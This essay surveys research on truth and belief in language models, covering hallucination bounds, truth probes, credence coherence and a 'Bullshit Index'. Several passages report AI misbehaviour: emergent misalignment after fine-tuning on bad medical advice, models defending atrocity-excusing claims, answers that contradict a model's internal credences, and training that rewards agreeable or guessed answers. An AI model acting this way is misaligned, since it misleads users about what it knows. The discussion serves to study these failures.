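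Learning to predict text could also teach a model to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that false statements tend to occur together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than other people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

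One test of whether falsehoods cluster used a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had certainly happened or certainly not happened. About 2 percent of the mentions were of events that had not happened, and two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. This evidence is rather indirect, because such a mention can be true, as when an article correctly reports that a meeting did not take place.

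Their main experiment is a toy model with a single layer. Each training example had four parts, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". In a true example both answers were right, and in a false one both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it has been given can predict the last item better. If there are very many possible answers, the saving is

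H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits,

where ρ is the proportion of true examples. This comes to 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

Even at 99 percent, the models learned the distinction. They memorised the right answers within the first 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 batches their internal states began to separate true examples from false ones. The mechanism compares the model's memorised answer for the first subject with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out, and a later step that rescales the signal makes the model more confident in its memorised answer for the second subject. If they don't match, the model spreads its probability more widely. When every training example was true, the fully trained models didn't learn the distinction.

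Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible route and don't expect real models to use exactly the same mechanism. In the toy world, "true" means only the answer that occurs most often with a given subject, so a misconception that most writers shared would count as true.

Still, the experiment shows that training on prediction can produce an internal difference between true and false continuations. Researchers have also found this difference with probes in full-sized models. But a model with this difference may not output the true continuation. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer in the next sentence was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. A model that can distinguish true text from false can use that ability to predict more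 accurately how false text continues, and pretraining rewards it for doing so.

### What post-training changes

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that later training gives a model a new function. They compare it with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. By contrast, they think WD-40 is still just a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker designed it to displace water and has apparently never reworked the basic product for lubrication. They think language models are more like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

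They also ask why anyone who reduces a model to next-token prediction doesn't reduce it further to a number cruncher, since its operations are all arithmetic. They reject that description because training shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens, and they think later training for other tasks likewise makes the model more than a token predictor. Their second argument is that "just a next-token predictor" leaves too much unexplained. Suppose one model can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, while another gives good baking advice but can't answer questions about baseball. Token prediction can't explain the difference, because both models do it.

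This is a good reply to the claim that models "just" predict text, but it doesn't show that the new function is to say what the evidence supports. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves mention training models to give answers that satisfy users and to use an agreeable tone. A model could become very good at either without its claims following the evidence any better than before.

However, post-training can change how a model produces an answer. In the 2025 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. Such questions are hard for models because the models receive words as tokens, here "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Both models had first learned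 to predict text, but DeepSeek-R1's answer depended on the letters in a way that DeepSeek-V3's apparently did not.

### The model and its surroundings

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, share the worry about fluent answers that nobody has checked, but they think Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare people and models unfairly. The comparison includes a person's body, social life, instruments, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes, but leaves out the search tools, interfaces and reviewers that usually surround a model. People on their own also reason badly from correlations and are overconfident, and science gets round this with written records, replication and hostile review. Much of the gap between human and machine judgement therefore comes from what the comparison includes on each side.

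They also object to the picture of a walk on a graph because it suggests fixed connections between words, whereas a model recomputes its probabilities from the whole context at every step. Even a perfect account of how a sentence was produced wouldn't settle how much trust it deserves, just as a lawyer can't judge whether an argument is sound from how the ink reached the page.

Their main example is a clinician who consults a language model. In one version, she asks a general-purpose chatbot. In the other, the same model is part of a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. She has to verify and countersign each claim before it enters the medical record. The model generates text in the same way in both versions, but the clinician can trace a claim to its source and reject it only in the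 second.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider such additions and reply that they make the answers look more reliable without giving the model any way to evaluate them. Both sides have a point, because they are assessing different things. The guideline and the clinician's check can justify the claim in the medical record, even if the model only drafted it. That doesn't show that the draft itself follows the guideline. If the model misreports a dose, the system prevents harm only if the clinician reads the passage carefully. Most people who use a chatbot have no such system and no duty to countersign anything.

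The objections to premises 3 and 4 defeat the claim that a model trained on prediction cannot follow evidence, but not the weaker claim that learning to predict text doesn't guarantee that it will. Krestnikov's consistent false rules are enough to establish the weaker claim, since the models that learned them had met their training objective.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues prove the stronger result that a model that matches the statistics of its training text must produce falsehoods about one class of facts, even if the text contains no errors. These errors come from the general task of fitting a model to a distribution of text. The proof does not depend on the model producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do, as the 2025 version notes.

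The proof begins with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| standing for how many there are of each. In the test, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, half of the items come from the training distribution and are therefore valid, and the other half are random picks from E. A language model can act as the judge. It classes a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Theorem 1 then states that

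err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the proportion of Is-It-Valid items that the model misjudges.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the training distribution produces texts above the threshold and how often the model does.

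Suppose a person's birthday is not in the model's training data and the only possible replies are the 365 dates. One is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so it classes every date as an error. This is right for the half of the test made up of wrong dates and wrong for the half made up of the correct date, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

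The proof treats the two ways of misjudging an item separately. If the model classes an error as valid, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of generation errors as to the rate of misjudgements.

The model may instead class valid texts as errors, which means it rates texts from the training distribution below the threshold. A calibrated model generates low-rated text as often as that text appears in the training distribution. Almost all of this output must be errors, because there are at most |V| valid texts among it and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|.

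Calibration matters to the theorem because pretraining tends to produce it. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by some factor and rescaling the total to 1 would lower the average penalty on the training text. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will therefore tend to make it during pretraining. This calibration requirement is weak because it concerns only one threshold.

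### Birthdays that appear once

Theorem 3 applies this to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible ones, and the training text contains only correct answers and abstentions.

How often will such a model meet a question whose answer it never saw in training? Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the training data alone. Imagine a birdwatcher with a notebook in which a fifth of all the entries are for species recorded only once. The one-off sightings suggest that many species are still missing, and Turing's estimate is that about a fifth of future sightings will be of species new to the notebook. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea for facts. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that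 the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The term with N allows for chance in which facts happened to get into the training data.

Suppose a model trains on 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are each the only statement about that person. The singleton rate is then 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero, and the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 percent. The error rate here is the proportion of wrong responses when questions about people come up as often as they do in the training data.

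The allowance for chance makes the theorem useless for small datasets. Only N varies in the table; the singleton rate stays at 20 percent, the number of wrong dates at 364 and δ at zero.

| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | no useful bound |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

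Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can be trained efficiently to have an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers. In the example with 100 million statements, this upper bound is 20.1 percent. So the lowest error rate a calibrated model could achieve in that example, however it is trained, is between 18 and 20.1 percent.

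The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays were missing from the training data, not the 20 million people mentioned once. Kalai and colleagues point out in their proof that a model can memorise any answer it has seen, even once. The singletons are used only to estimate how often people with missing birthdays come up. Since the trained model can't depend on answers it never saw, we can imagine choosing those answers at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, its judgments of those answers in the Is-It-Valid test are then no better than chance.

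The theorem also helps explain why the invented dates sound so sure. Obituary writers know when the person was born, so they state the date without hedging. A calibrated model states dates about as often as these writers do, even for people it has no information about. It has learned how often people make such claims, but it lacks the evidence they had.

### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 3 assumes that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real data to raise the model's error rate, though they don't prove by how much. They also assume that each answer can be written in only one way and that users ask about the same things as the training text, in the same proportions. More importantly, the theorem applies only to facts that have no pattern. A person's name may offer a clue to her nationality, so a model could guess nationalities far better than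 the theorem would suggest, but a name offers almost no clue to her birthday. For capital cities, which appear often in training text, the singleton rate is close to zero, so the bound gives no information.

Models also make errors that Theorem 3 doesn't explain. People usually mention a published book or article in several places, including the author's website and other people's reference lists, so few references should be singletons. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

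Calibration is the assumption most relevant to models in actual use. A model that had memorised all the birthdays in its training data and replied "I don't know" about everyone else would make no errors. But it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it would abstain where the training text would have given a date. In the example above, δ would be about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no lower bound on errors. This model would predict text less well than the calibrated one, but its claims would follow the evidence much better.

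Kalai and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the 2025 version, stating that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining. Their example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and replies "I don't know" to everything it can't look up or calculate. Post-training can make a language model behave more like this system because the model no longer has to minimise the penalty for predicting text, although scoring that rewards guessing can have the opposite effect.

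Search tools avoid the bound in a different way. The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that the model has no access to the answers missing from its training data, but a model that finds the obituary online has one of those answers. Theorem 1 still applies, but the model can judge the date correctly once it has the page, so err_iiv falls. Search doesn't guarantee that the model will copy the date accurately or abstain when it finds nothing.

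*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for every model. One of its proofs lists all possible models, assigns each a different question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than the model's output. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. But the proof counts any mismatch as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" would count as one. It also defines the correct answers by reference to what the models output, whereas real facts, such as a person's birthday, don't depend on a model's output.

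Another proof by Mohsin and colleagues uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will stop or run forever. Mohsin and colleagues infer that a model must hallucinate about infinitely many programs, but they consider only models that have to answer yes or no. They acknowledge that a model could refuse to answer, and describe this as revealing incompleteness. But a model that replied "I can't tell whether this program will stop" wouldn't have made anything up. Their results do show that no model can answer every question correctly.

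## Do models have internal states that work like beliefs?

People can learn about the world from a language model whether or not the model believes anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) compares this to animal tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow doesn't know anything about animals. So an internal difference between true and false text, which even a toy model can develop by learning to predict, isn't by itself a belief.

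*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work on it. An economist can pay people for forecasts using a formula that gives them the highest average earnings if they report their real credence, but a chatbot can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and edit every number inside an open-weight model, which nobody can do with a brain.

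### The four requirements

Accuracy means the representation is mostly right about facts the model should have learned in training. A measure that gave "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" the same score would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model's evidence could be misleading. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and true beliefs better explain why a model performs well.

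A representation is coherent if the way it classifies related claims as true or false is consistent. One that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true is incoherent. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent representation can't mark both as true or both as false. Coherence is a weak requirement by itself because the claims that are true in a novel can also be consistent with each other.

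Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. A measure that worked for comparisons of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail this requirement, and nobody could rely on it for a subject they hadn't checked. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly for the researcher's convenience, since a model could track the truth in different ways for different subjects.

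Finally, the model has to use the representation in producing its output. Suppose someone is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter edits the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model recommends the umbrella exactly as before, the representation fails this requirement. Use is hard to test in general because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. A model that aimed to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs, but it would say different things from an honest model.

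### Credence from token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim p without looking at its activations. They consider the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". The total is as(p). The probabilities of all the ways of disagreeing add up to ds(p), and the credence is

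cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model gives agreement a probability of 0.63, disagreement 0.07, and evasions such as "As an AI, I can't comment on that" the remaining 0.30. Its credence is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.07), or 0.9. Without the division, its credence would be 0.63, and evasion would look like doubt.

The formula produces a number for any model, even one without beliefs, so Hofweber and colleagues need a separate argument that models have beliefs to measure. They point out that someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. A belief is defective if it is false, but an internal state in a model straight out of pretraining serves its function if it helps to predict the text, even if it misrepresents the world, so they conclude that such models generally don't have beliefs. Fine-tuning that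 rewards truthfulness can give these states the new function of representing the world accurately, and they may then become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the worry that human raters can only reward what they themselves think is true.

On this account, whether a model has beliefs depends on its history as well as on how it works now. A pretrained model could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still have no beliefs according to Hofweber and colleagues, and measuring its activations would not settle the disagreement.

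### Do the credences add up?

Credences should obey the axioms of probability. If a model's credence that it will rain is 0.7, its credence that it won't should be 0.3. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Freedman and Toni (2025), who found that models can't report credences that satisfy even the basic axioms.

Other studies measure the size of the violations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a train a 60 percent chance of being late if it snows and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, and puts the chance of snow at 30 percent. The overall chance of a late train must then be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 25 percent, so an overall estimate of 40 percent would be incoherent. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the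 model reasoned, and models were more likely to be wrong where it occurred.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures models' credences from their activations instead of their answers. These credences were rarely exactly coherent, but they generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. More capable models also seem to do better. Imran and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger pretrained models revise their credences more closely in line with probability theory. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a single hidden number can predict a model's varied responses about the same claim. The probabilities that models state in words measured that number fairly well, especially in highly capable models.

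People's credences don't obey the axioms exactly either, so small violations are a poor reason to deny that models have beliefs.

### How a truth probe works

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a signal in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a text. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure for truth probes:

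1. They collect labelled statements, such as 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and save the activations at the final full stop, where the model has taken in the whole sentence. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers. They subtract the average list, which leaves the differences between sentences.
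3. Using 70 percent of the sentences, they fit a list of 4,096 weights, w, so that P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h)) is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Here h is the sentence's list, and w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. The list w is called the truth direction.
4. They test the probe on the remaining 30 percent, and then on other kinds of statement that played no part in the fitting.

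If each list had only two numbers, w might be (2, −1). For a sentence with activations (0.8, −0.4), w·h would be 2.0, and the probe would give the sentence an 88 percent probability of being true.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. Testing on new topics is important because a probe trained only on statements about cities may have learned something about cities rather than truth.

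Early probes performed poorly on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell reported accurate probes in 2023, but their dataset contained no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein recount that adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced accuracy on common facts from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A method that searched for coherent representations without using truth labels also failed on negations.

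Researchers can easily add negations to the training statements. A harder problem is that they have to use settled facts, which share properties other than truth. For example, settled facts are easy to verify online, and most people in the West believe them. A probe could detect either property instead of truth and still get a perfect score.

### Where truth directions stop working

Poulis and colleagues show that a probe's trouble with negation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities is almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 it gets negated sentences backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers it classifies both kinds well. A likely explanation is that the early layers encode whether a city and a country go together, and later layers account for the effect of "not".

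Statements that require several steps are harder for probes. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", with a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can just compare two facts, got an AUROC of only 0.57 on the lists of five. A probe trained on the lists of five got 0.82, so the information was present, but in a different direction. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

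The truth direction also depends on instructions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction was nearly at right angles to the one found without the question. The question also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96 when the question was included, but transferred only weakly without it.

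The four models in this study had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the decline. A more complex probe might find a common representation that a single direction misses.

### Truth or the model's own opinion?

Models usually endorse correct answers and reject wrong ones, so a probe trained to tell the two apart may be detecting the model's opinion of an answer rather than its correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated opinion from correctness. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and separately asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. In Lu's illustration, a model calculates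 14 × 14 as 197, then gives an 86 percent probability to "Yes" when asked whether it believes that answer is correct.

Testing a probe on wrong answers that the model endorses and right answers that it rejects shows whether the probe detects truth or the model's opinion. A probe for truth should score the rejected right answers higher, and a probe for opinion should do the opposite. Lu trained probes on correctness alone in one subject and tested them on these two kinds of answers in the other. In all eight combinations, the probe tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher (AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that order). Lu then estimated separate directions for opinion and correctness. The opinion direction carried over to the other subject every time (0.57 to 0.93), while the correctness direction scored below chance (0.17 to 0.44).

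Lu kept only questions that the model answered inconsistently and judgements that it made confidently, so these cases don't show how often probes go wrong on ordinary output. They are also weaker evidence against the claim that models have beliefs than against the claim that probes detect truth. People can hold false beliefs, so a probe for beliefs should follow the model's opinion even when the model is wrong.

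However, the "opinion" may be simpler than a belief. Lu notes that a model's assessment of its own answer could depend on familiarity, fluency or a general tendency to endorse its own output. Cheang and colleagues (2026), whom Lu cites, argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled knowledge, not whether the answer is true. A false answer made of well-remembered pieces could then produce the same internal state as a correct one.

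### When a probe beats reading the answer

A probe can separate valid from invalid conclusions even when the model's answers don't. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others were invalid because of a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for forms of argument absent from its training data. However, a probe requires access to activations, which most users don't have, and in other cases the answer itself may be nearly as informative.

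Most of this information was available without a probe. The model always gave "YES" a higher score than "NO", but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this gap gave an AUROC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent by moving the cut-off between the two answers, using one number fitted on other problems. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the gap's.

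The small model is also a problem for the credence formula. If we count only "yes" and "no", the formula gives all 1,200 conclusions a credence above one half. The model still mostly answered "YES" when the researchers negated the question, so in most cases the formula would also give a credence above one half to the claim that the same conclusion did not follow. The model's credences are informative only when compared with each other.

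Villuri and colleagues also checked how far the probe depended on plausibility. It scored 0.962 when the model had the premises and 0.817 when the model had only the conclusions, so much of the signal reflected how the conclusion sounded by itself. But when the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of the things they mentioned, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which shows that in those cases the model had worked something out from the evidence in the prompt.

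Probes did worse when models wrote their own conclusions. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can see without a probe, so a probe's success in such a setting is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

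### Does a model believe its lines?

An actor who plays Aristotle can say that the Sun orbits the Earth without believing it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the same is true of models. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin and some figures typical of their time. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the character would have rejected, also false and on similar topics.

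They scaled their truth probe so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. In one test, they inserted a false claim as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

The table gives the results for Llama. Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training goes further and trains the model on a description of the character's outlook and on the model's own reflections in character. The last row shows, for comparison, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples (here, bad medical advice) makes a model misbehave much more widely.

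| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are about the characters' false beliefs. In the last row, the shift covers only claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of claims.

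After persona fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. It defended the character's true beliefs 65 percent of the time, but it usually abandoned the false ones under mild pressure, often while staying in the role. Prompting the model to play a character also changed its internal representation of truth very little. Ordinary role-play therefore looks like acting, while deeper kinds of training change something closer to belief.

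Probe scores and behaviour are only loosely related. After Open Character Training, the model defended its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, although its probe scores had shifted less than half as much. The fine-tuned characters defended claims with low probe scores about 7 percent of the time and claims with high scores 27 percent of the time.

Plausibility may also affect these scores. The characters' false beliefs scored an average of 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, only 0.05 higher than before it, so they already scored far above the average falsehood before any role-play. Outdated science sounds more plausible than a random error, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may measure how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than belief.

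### Changing the representation

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. They found the direction from the average activations for incorrect answers to the average for correct ones. Adding one unit of this direction to the activations in an intermediate layer multiplied the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 11. The effect appeared in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, while adding random directions had almost no effect.

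The same change raised the odds of whichever letter the instructions used for "correct", as a belief about the answer should, so the direction did not simply make the word "Yes" more likely. The change multiplied the odds of "A" by 3.7 when "A" meant correct and "B" meant incorrect, but it multiplied the odds of "B" by only 1.6 when the letters were swapped.

The study also suggests that better methods can recover some uniformity. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the AUROC of the original probe fell from 0.815 to 0.650. Jang and colleagues identified the directions in which activations change when only the instructions change, and removed them from the probe, which raised the AUROC to 0.802.

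Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested larger models with competing answers. For example, they might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. To measure how strongly "Paris" was present while the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run, where they replaced the "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the output mentioned Paris. When they amplified one of the two answers in Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the final scores moved in the intended direction in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

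This is good evidence that the model uses the representations in answering. However, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as whatever representation guides the response, even if the model doesn't hold it to be true. A strong association with New York would count as a belief, so their result isn't evidence that the representations are accurate.

### Can a model tell what it knows?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a language model can't register its own uncertainty. Several findings count against this. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct, as *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* notes. In Lu's experiment, the activations at the end of an answer, recorded before anyone asked the model whether it endorsed that answer, predicted whether it would.

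But a model could estimate its accuracy without access to its own states. For example, it could guess that a question about an obscure actor is harder than one about a film star. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), whom Lu cites, used such surface cues to reproduce performance that appears introspective.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues designed a test that is harder to pass in this way. They gave each of two models 30 questions, labelled 1, 2 or 3 by how strongly a certain answer was present in that model's activations, and asked it to label new questions without telling it what the labels meant. The models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and each predicted its own activations better than the other model's.

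The researchers then inserted the representation of the false answer into Gemma's activations. Gemma rated that answer as strongly present for 47 percent of questions, up from 17 percent, and its ratings for the true answer fell. Inserting an unrelated representation made little difference. Surface cues can't explain the change in ratings, because the text stayed the same. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues still think that showing a separate monitoring process would require tracing the mechanism.

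These tests are therefore evidence that models have some metacognition, although the ability is modest. A model that can rate its uncertainty when asked may still fail to express it in an ordinary answer.

### Which requirements do models meet?

The evidence supports a different verdict for each requirement.

| Requirement | Verdict | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Met for simple, well-known facts; weak for counting and multi-step arithmetic | Open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters |
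| Coherence | Met approximately, with large differences between models | Answers of seven frontier models; activations in other models |
| Uniformity | Met only in part, since directions change with the task, layer and instructions | Open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters |
| Use | Met in tests with two competing answers | Open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters |

It is reasonable to say that language models have something that works like a belief about simple facts, such as the location of Paris. The case is much weaker for claims that take several steps to check, and nobody has found a single representation of truth that works for everything a model says. Most of the experiments on activations used models much less capable than the best current ones, so they can't show how uniform the representations are in the strongest models.

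Even a perfect truth signal would leave out the reasons for a claim. Suppose a probe gives "Adam Kalai was born on 14 October" a score of 0.9. The model might have found the date in a careful biography or a misprinted conference programme, or the date might just seem familiar. The score could be the same in all three cases. If the organisers withdrew the programme, the score wouldn't show whether this claim depended on it, or which others did. A separate record could store that information.

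Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness, so a representation could similarly meet all four of their requirements even if some of the true claims it marked as true were lucky guesses. None of the requirements concerns what a claim is based on.

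## Do models say what their internal states indicate?

A model can state a claim even when its internal states indicate that the claim is false or doubtful. Qwen3-0.6B came close to doing this on the logic problems, where its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but it answered "YES" to all of them.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish such failures from honest mistakes, in which a model is confident but wrong. Only better knowledge can remove honest mistakes, but an unsure model could express its uncertainty even if it can't determine whether its answer is right. They call this faithful uncertainty, which means that the wording of each answer should match the model's internal uncertainty about it. A model should use "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and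 "I am uncertain" when it might well give a conflicting one. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday were unfaithful as well as false, because all three differed and none was hedged.

A claim can be faithful to a model's internal state without being justified. If that state indicates certainty about a birthday for no good reason, stating the date without hedging is still faithful.

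### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a way to measure how loosely a model's claims follow its credences, based on Frankfurt's idea of speech that is indifferent to the truth. For each statement in a set, they record the model's credence, p, and whether the model claims that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = (M₁ − M₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

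M₁ is the average credence in the statements the model claims are true, and M₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the credences, and q is the proportion of statements the model claims are true. r is an ordinary correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

If a model has credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four statements and asserts only the first two, M₁ is 0.85 and M₀ is 0.15. The standard deviation of the credences is 0.354 and q is 0.5, so r = 0.70 / 0.354 × 0.5 = 0.99, and the index is 0.01. If the model also asserts the third statement, M₁ falls to 0.63, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35.

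| Credences of the statements asserted | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | undefined | undefined |

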